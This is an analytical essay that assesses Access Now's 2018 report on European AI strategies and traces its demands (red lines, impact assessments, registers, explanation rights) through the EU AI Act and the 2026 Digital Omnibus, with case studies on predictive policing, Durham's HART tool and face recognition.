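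AlgorithmWatch welcomed the report in November 2018 as "a good starting point". It considered the finding that many countries had barely begun important, and saw great value in Access Now's call to assess AI's effects on human rights sector by sector. Its main criticism, besides the vagueness of the term "AI", was that Access Now had missed relevant rules by following the governments' own framing. For example, France's strategy scored 1 for the right to a human decision-maker, although French law has contained a right against fully automated decisions since 1978. Denmark scored 1 in every row, although the GDPR applies there as it does in Germany. The scores reflect what governments wrote about AI in 2018 and are a poor guide to how well their laws protected people.

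### The case for waiting

Most of the governments thought it was too early for AI-specific laws, partly for commercial reasons. Denmark wanted "more agile" regulation to support new business models, and a Finnish report said rules on access to data should be based on the data's importance to business, "not on data protection first".

The Lords committee had asked many witnesses about regulation, and few could name a specific rule they wanted, so it concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. Several governments also hoped that research would make AI systems easier to explain, which could make some rules unnecessary. The GDPR had applied for only six months, so nobody knew how much it would achieve.

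Access Now concedes much of this. It warns against "knee-jerk lawmaking" and cites NetzDG and the EU's copyright proposals as laws that legislators may not have thought through. In the report, it suggests that existing human rights and data protection principles may already be effective if authorities enforce them. *Mapping artificial intelligence strategies in Europe*, a summary Access Now published the same month, drops the "may" and calls them "already effective tools".

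The mapping report's main reply is that AI was already influencing important decisions, but it also makes a comparison with cars. In 1965 the American campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on carmakers that had refused to add basic safety features. Safety then became a selling point, especially for European cars. A former car executive recalled that common rules meant no company had to fear losing out to a less careful rival.

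The seat belt comparison is of limited help. Volvo's three-point seat belt dates from 1959, so by 1965 legislators could require a device that already worked. In 2018 nobody could build a large neural network that reliably explained its own decisions. A better example is Oakland, California, where police must take any planned purchase of surveillance technology to a city privacy commission, a rule that works even if nobody can explain a network's decisions.

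Access Now is right that some uses needed rules immediately. Its case for a general AI law is weaker, since a law written in 2018 would have been designed for narrow systems and would soon have needed rewriting. Access Now wanted rules that were sensitive to context but consistent across the EU, because differing national rules would let companies choose the most lenient country. It did not say whether that required one new law or better enforcement of existing ones.

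### What data protection law misses

Access Now found that governments had paid little attention to their own data protection regulators. The Article 29 Working Party had published detailed criteria for the "high-risk" data processing that requires an impact assessment. Access Now thought most AI applied to people would meet these criteria, but no national strategy discussed this. The Working Party had also said that inferences count as personal data, so data protection law still applies when a company guesses someone's ethnicity from a postcode.

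On the chart, the regulators' average score is a third of a point higher than the EU strategy's. The gap is still a third of a point without the rows on privacy, data protection and human decision-makers, because both averages fall by about the same amount. Those three of the twelve rows favour the regulators, since they cover the regulators' own subjects.

Still, Access Now warns that data protection is "not a panacea", and its best example is the neighbourhood crime map. The American company PredPol sold software that predicts where crimes will happen. According to Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, the software uses the type, place and time of past crimes, and assumes that some crimes lead to others nearby, as earthquakes lead to aftershocks. The map contains no names, so people in a high-risk area have no personal data in it to inspect or correct.

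The bias in such a map can also sustain itself. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 20 offences there and 10 in the second. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences will again send twice as many officers to the first district. If detection depends on patrols, the next month's figures will show the same gap and seem to confirm the forecast, even though both districts have the same amount of drug crime. The problem is smaller for burglary, which victims often report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

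Anti-discrimination law fits better here because it can apply to practices that put a whole group at a disadvantage. Access Now found that governments had done "surprisingly little" to apply it to AI. AlgorithmWatch similarly proposed that EU employment equality law could protect platform workers managed by algorithms. Newer rules still largely exclude crime maps. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, adopted in 2024, bans some predictions about individuals, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover predictions about places. Access Now described Kent Police as a current user of PredPol, but the force had dropped it in 2018 after five years. A superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show whether it reduced crime.

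Even where data protection law applies, it does not fit machine learning well. Purpose limitation requires a stated purpose for using data and rules out incompatible reuse, so it conflicts with projects that search old data for new patterns. The Working Party's guidance on consent makes this harder, since a company cannot ask people to agree to undefined future innovations. Meanwhile, the French strategy described the state's huge central databases as "underexploited" and proposed opening them up.

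The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury, and the ICO found that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. Access Now asks how regulators can reconcile purpose limitation with this kind of work, but does not propose an answer. The conflict is narrower than Access Now suggests, because the GDPR generally allows the reuse of data for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards. The European Data Protection Supervisor had also sensibly proposed that data collected for research should not influence decisions about particular people without their knowledge or consent. The harder cases are commercial, where a company wants to find a pattern and then use it on its customers.

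Some harms fall on people whose data nobody has used. Navigation apps, for example, send drivers through quiet residential streets to avoid traffic. A town in New Jersey closed its side streets to non-residents after thousands of commuters filled them, and residents of a Maryland suburb reported fake crashes so the apps would send drivers elsewhere. An individual right to see or delete data would not have helped either group. Villani had proposed collective rights over data for problems of scale, but the other eleven papers scored in that row all got a 1.

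Most of the papers did not address elections, another collective problem, even after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ten of the thirteen scored 1. The ICO received the only 3 because it called for an "ethical pause" in targeted political advertising.

### The Durham tool

Policing was probably the most serious omission. The Commission promised to support AI in the justice system without discussing the risks, while police forces in Nice, Kent and Durham were already testing or using predictive tools. Access Now inaccurately describes Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) as software for deciding whether to grant police bail. According to the magazine article it cites, *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, HART helped officers decide whom to refer to Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that allowed people who completed it to avoid prosecution. Only suspects with a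 "moderate" risk of reoffending were eligible, so a score that was too high or too low could exclude someone who should have qualified.

HART learned from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 facts about each suspect, mostly criminal history but also age, gender and postcode. Its 509 decision trees each voted for low, moderate or high risk. One man received 414 votes for high risk, 87 for moderate and 8 for low, and a court later convicted him of murder.

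*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that HART was right about 62.8% of suspects when the developers tested it on records from 2013. In use, its accuracy for people arrested in 2016 and 2017 was 53.8%, against 52.2% for custody officers, according to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022). The tool hardly improved on the officers' own judgement, which is a better objection than the comparison to flipping a coin in Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. That comparison is unfair because a random choice among three categories would be right only a third of the time.

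Access Now was mainly concerned about the postcodes, which can reveal a suspect's class or ethnicity. Durham police planned to remove one of the two postcode variables. HART's developers had warned in 2017 that extra policing in high-risk postcodes could lead to more arrests there and so raise later scores, as with the crime maps. Fair Trials reports that the force also bought neighbourhood profiles from the data company Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Low Income Workers". HART did not use race as a variable, but the "Asian Heritage" profile comes very close to it.

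Data protection law did apply to HART, because it scored named people. But the law's strongest protection covers decisions that software makes alone, and in Durham an officer made the final decision. Access Now had pointed out this gap in general terms, noting that most AI systems involve a human, however much the software influences the result. In early results, officers' own forecasts agreed with HART's only 55.5% of the time, so it mattered which forecast prevailed. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, told MPs that officers did sometimes go against HART's forecast, but she could not say how often, so nobody could tell whether human oversight was real.

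HART assessed about 12,200 people, according to Fair Trials. Durham police say they stopped using it in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep updating it and to meet ethical and legal standards. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, accepted for publication in 2026, still uses HART as one of its four main cases and lists retraining among ten ethical challenges for such tools.

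### No-go areas

In a short passage headed "No-go areas for AI?", Access Now asks whether some AI tools should be off limits to public or private bodies. Experts it had consulted suggested police face recognition and autonomous weapons as candidates. Access Now overstates when it writes that none of the papers dealt with the question. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had banned self-driving cars from discriminating between people in an accident, and Villani wanted limits on predictive algorithms in law enforcement. Even HART's developers were open to bans. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin, argued that algorithms should not be used at all for some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life or the basics of a fair trial.

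The recommendation that follows is stronger than the passage. Access Now recommends that governments limit their own use of AI, prohibit uses that cause human rights harms, and regularly review these red lines as technology and policy change. It does not say who would decide whether a use is harmful, or how serious the harm must be. Read literally, the rule would ban any system that ever harmed a right, which is stricter than human rights law, since most rights allow proportionate restrictions. Access Now did not name particular uses it wanted banned until later campaigns.

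The recommended ban on harmful government uses also leaves out private companies, although the passage includes a question about them. It would not stop an insurer from searching customers' social media posts to set their premiums, a practice Access Now describes elsewhere. Access Now asks whether this is a "soft, privatised form of social credit scoring".

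## How the 2018 demands fared in the AI Act

Access Now's first chance to press for red lines came through Fanny Hidvégi, who sat on the Commission's expert group. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but dealt only with ethics and robustness. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote that industry members had insisted on dropping the phrase "red lines", and called the result ethics washing. Access Now responded that the EU had dealt with ethics and should now turn to human rights. In June 2019 the group did recommend a ban on mass scoring of individuals. It also recommended that rules become stricter as risk rises, an approach Access Now later opposed.

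By February 2020, Access Now was calling for bans on specific uses of AI. Its paper *The design, development, and deployment of AI systems in the EU* listed mass scoring of citizens and technologies that claim to predict behaviour, such as emotion recognition and AI lie detectors. It also called for mandatory human rights impact assessments and binding criteria, applying to every sector, to decide whether a use of AI should be allowed at all. For facial recognition, it asked only for a moratorium on uses that enable mass surveillance.

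Later that year Access Now and the Vodafone Institute published a follow-up to the mapping report, *Europe's approach to artificial intelligence*. This time Access Now relied on interviews and roundtables with officials, companies, academics and campaigners. Most participants favoured some EU intervention. They agreed most on transparency, although some doubted that it would produce trust. Some governments wanted a "light-touch" law. Access Now concluded that the debate was moving from ethics to human rights, and that more people were calling for bans. Participants spoke on condition that their views would not be attributed, so readers cannot check how far these findings depended on who took part.

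### Rights or risks

In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks. It reasoned that people keep their rights whatever the level of risk, and that a company assessing its own product would weigh those rights against its own interests. Under a rights-based law, the developer would first have to show that a use was compatible with human rights, and testing or paperwork could not make an incompatible use lawful.

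The Commission preferred to sort uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, impose detailed duties on high-risk ones, require some others to be transparent, and leave the rest largely alone. Its main argument was proportionality. Recruitment software can keep someone from getting a job, while a spam filter rarely harms anyone. A small company can also look up a list of high-risk uses more easily than it can analyse human rights law. A 2021 working document from the Council of the European Union, which represents member states' governments, describes the proposed bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

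Business representatives at Access Now's roundtables supported sorting AI by risk but wanted no legal duties to apply before a product reached the market. Concerns about cost have persisted, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites several scholars who fear that compliance duties will slow innovation and the use of AI.

Access Now's objection to a risk-based law is hard to reconcile with its 2018 reports, in which it called for rules sensitive to context, stricter duties for governments and independent audits of high-risk systems. The GDPR, its preferred model, also requires impact assessments only for high-risk processing. And since most human rights permit proportionate restrictions, a rights-based law would still need someone to judge how serious each harm was. The objection is much stronger when it concerns who makes that judgement. Annex III of the final Act lists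 high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and many police uses. But under Article 6(3), a provider, the company that develops or sells the system, may decide that its product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

In practice, Access Now soon worked within the risk-based structure. It said the Commission had taken minimal steps in its April 2021 proposal and had to go further. That November it joined more than 110 organisations in a statement demanding changes. According to Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, these included more bans, duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, and individual rights to redress. The groups also wanted a way to update every risk category, including the bans. In May 2022 the coalition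 turned the statement into draft amendments, and Access Now led the drafting of one, *Future Proofing the Risk-Based Approach of the EU AI Act*.

Access Now compromised on the structure of the law but hardened its position on particular technologies. In 2018 it had asked whether police face recognition should be off limits. By May 2022 it wanted to ban all remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public places. The ban would cover live and recorded images and public and private users, without exceptions.

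### What the Act grants

The Commission proposed four bans. The Act adopted in 2024 had eight, and amendments in 2026 brought the total to ten. The table compares Access Now's main demands with the law.

| Demand | What the Act provides | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Article 5 bans ten practices | Exceptions for police and borders |
| Impact assessment | Article 27 requires one before some high-risk uses | Most private employers exempt; no duty to abandon a system |
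| Public reporting | Articles 49 and 71 create an EU database of high-risk systems | Police and migration entries are not public |
| Human oversight | Article 14 requires that people can override or stop high-risk systems | No right to a human decision |
| Explanation | Article 86 lets people ask about a system's role in a decision | Other laws may restrict it |
| Complaint | Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator | No right to a ruling or compensation |

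The bans cover some of what Access Now requested in 2020. Companies and governments may not use social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the context the data came from. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border authorities may. The Act classes lie detectors as high-risk in policing and migration, so authorities can use them if the Act's conditions for high-risk systems are met. The ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a tool like Durham's HART, which used criminal records, would probably not have been banned.

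The duty to assess the effect on human rights falls mainly on deployers, the organisations that use a system. The main groups covered, according to Recital 96, are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do an assessment. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, and deployers must send the results to a regulator. Article 27 does not include the public consultation or the duty to abandon overly risky systems that Access Now proposed in 2018.

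Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, with a summary of the impact assessment. But entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the areas in which Andersen most wanted scrutiny, go into a secure section that only the Commission and regulators can see.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and disregard their results. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Two people must normally verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this check for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

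The right to an explanation improves on the GDPR, because Article 86 lets affected people ask what part the AI played even when a human makes the final decision. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, and governments can pass laws that restrict it, for instance in police investigations.

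The right to complain is weaker. Under Article 85, market surveillance authorities (the regulators that check whether products comply with the law) must take complaints into account when they plan their work, but they do not owe the complainant a decision. Recital 170 justifies this on the grounds that existing law already provides effective remedies. That is sometimes true, as the court ruling against the Dutch welfare system SyRI showed, but such lawsuits are slow and expensive.

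The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security or military purposes. When the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. That verdict fits the police exceptions well, but it undervalues Articles 27, 85 and 86, none of which was in the Commission's proposal.

### A camera at a festival

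Suppose police in an EU city want to use live face recognition at a street festival, as British police did at Notting Hill in 2017. Their watch list contains a missing child, a murder suspect and 40 people wanted for pickpocketing.

Article 5 bans live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder but not ordinary theft, so police may not use live identification to look for pickpockets.

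The police also need a national law that permits such use. Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they must complete an impact assessment, register the system, and obtain authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can register later and request authorisation within 24 hours of starting. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. They cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person because of a match alone.

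These are serious safeguards, but the cameras would still scan everyone at the festival. At the error rate in Andersen's border example, searching for two people in a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 100 false alerts. Visitors could not learn about the system from the EU database, because its entry would be in the secure section.

The police could avoid most of these conditions by recording the festival and searching the footage afterwards, which the Act does not ban. From December 2027, such searches will count as high-risk, and police will usually have to request authorisation within 48 hours, though not when they first identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the crime. An intelligence service that ran the same cameras solely for national security would be exempt from the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, which eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises,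 this exemption should be read narrowly, but visitors could not easily find out who was running the cameras or why.

Access Now's 2022 amendment would have prohibited searches of both live and recorded footage, even for a missing child. In December 2022 the member states agreed in the Council that police should be able to use live identification in exceptional cases where it was strictly necessary. The missing child is the best argument for their position. If officers know that a kidnapper is taking a child through a particular station, scanning faces there for an hour is hard to condemn. The case for a complete ban is that a city must install the cameras before the emergency, and can later widen the watch list by changing the law. Access Now's position makes more sense as an objection to that infrastructure than as a claim that every search would be disproportionate.

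### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, before most of its rules on high-risk systems applied. To Vima's *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* quotes an official who insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". The amendments became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the high-risk rules were delayed because governments were slow to set up regulators and because the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late.

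As of December 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the following dates:

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes made without consent and for child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
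| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus delayed the Annex III rules, including those on impact assessments and human oversight, by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not postpone the articles on the database, complaints and explanations. However, the database and the right to an explanation depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems also start in December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant probably cannot use the right to an explanation in Article 86 and has to rely on the GDPR.

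People can already complain about a banned practice, though finding the right office may be hard. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Governments should have appointed their regulators by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time the Omnibus became law, lists only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their central contact point and three more that were awaiting national decisions.

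The rules for existing systems matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and placing one unit on the market is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that sells a single copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI in the EU's large migration and police databases has until the end of 2030, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

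Access Now opposed the Omnibus throughout. In April 2026 it signed EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), which asked the EU institutions to reject it. In June it joined eight other groups in a longer analysis, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which urged members of the European Parliament to vote against the agreed text. The groups argued that the Commission should have provided guidance and funded regulators instead of reopening the law, and that the delay gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline. They also feared that deployers would fill in a data protection assessment and call it a human rights assessment. The Omnibus allows an organisation to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment but keeps the separate duty to assess the impact on human rights, so whether that fear is borne out depends largely on the official template.

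Access Now had asked since 2021 for a way to add prohibitions as technology changed, and the Omnibus added two. The nine groups accepted that the harms these bans target were severe, but complained that legislators had rushed the bans through a simplification law, bypassing the Act's own review procedure. They also warned that the ban on intimate images could lead companies to remove lawful adult content. The final wording partly meets this concern by not making a general-purpose system illegal merely because someone misuses it, provided that its developer has taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

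Future of Privacy Forum considers the Omnibus a targeted change that left the core of the Act alone, whereas the nine groups call it a rollback. The first description is closer to the legal text, since nearly all the duties survive. The groups' case is strongest on the delay, because a duty that has not started does very little for someone assessed by a high-risk system in 2027, and the exemption for older systems will prolong that gap. Their suggestion that guidance and money would have been enough is less convincing, because neither could have produced the missing standards by August 2026.

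### How much was Access Now's doing?

Access Now called for red lines, impact assessments and public registers throughout its work from 2018 to 2026, but this is not evidence that it influenced the AI Act. Many other groups made the same demands and, by Access Now's own account, shared the work of the campaign. Of the 14 sets of amendments in May 2022, Access Now led or shared the drafting of six, mainly on biometrics, emotion recognition and migration. EDRi led on impact assessments and redress, AlgorithmWatch on public transparency, and the Polish group Panoptykon Foundation on explanations to affected people. Fair Trials and EDRi led on predictive policing.

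The coalition had demanded impact assessments, complaints and explanations before the European Parliament added them to its version of the law in June 2023, which suggests that the coalition mattered. Parliament also voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public, but had to accept exceptions in negotiations with the governments. The campaigners did best in Parliament and lost most of their ground on policing, where governments had the most at stake. These losses included much of the work that Access Now had led itself.

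Official bodies had also pressed for some of the same changes. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights recommended impact assessments in December 2020. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch with an important role in protecting fundamental rights, but names these two bodies alongside them. Access Now very likely helped to widen the list of bans, but it is much harder to connect any article of the Act to the 2018 reports.

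Campaigning had a clearer effect on the Omnibus. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they themselves had declared not to be high-risk. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), and legislators kept the requirement. However, legislators removed the company's reasons for exempting itself and the countries where it sells the system from the public entry.
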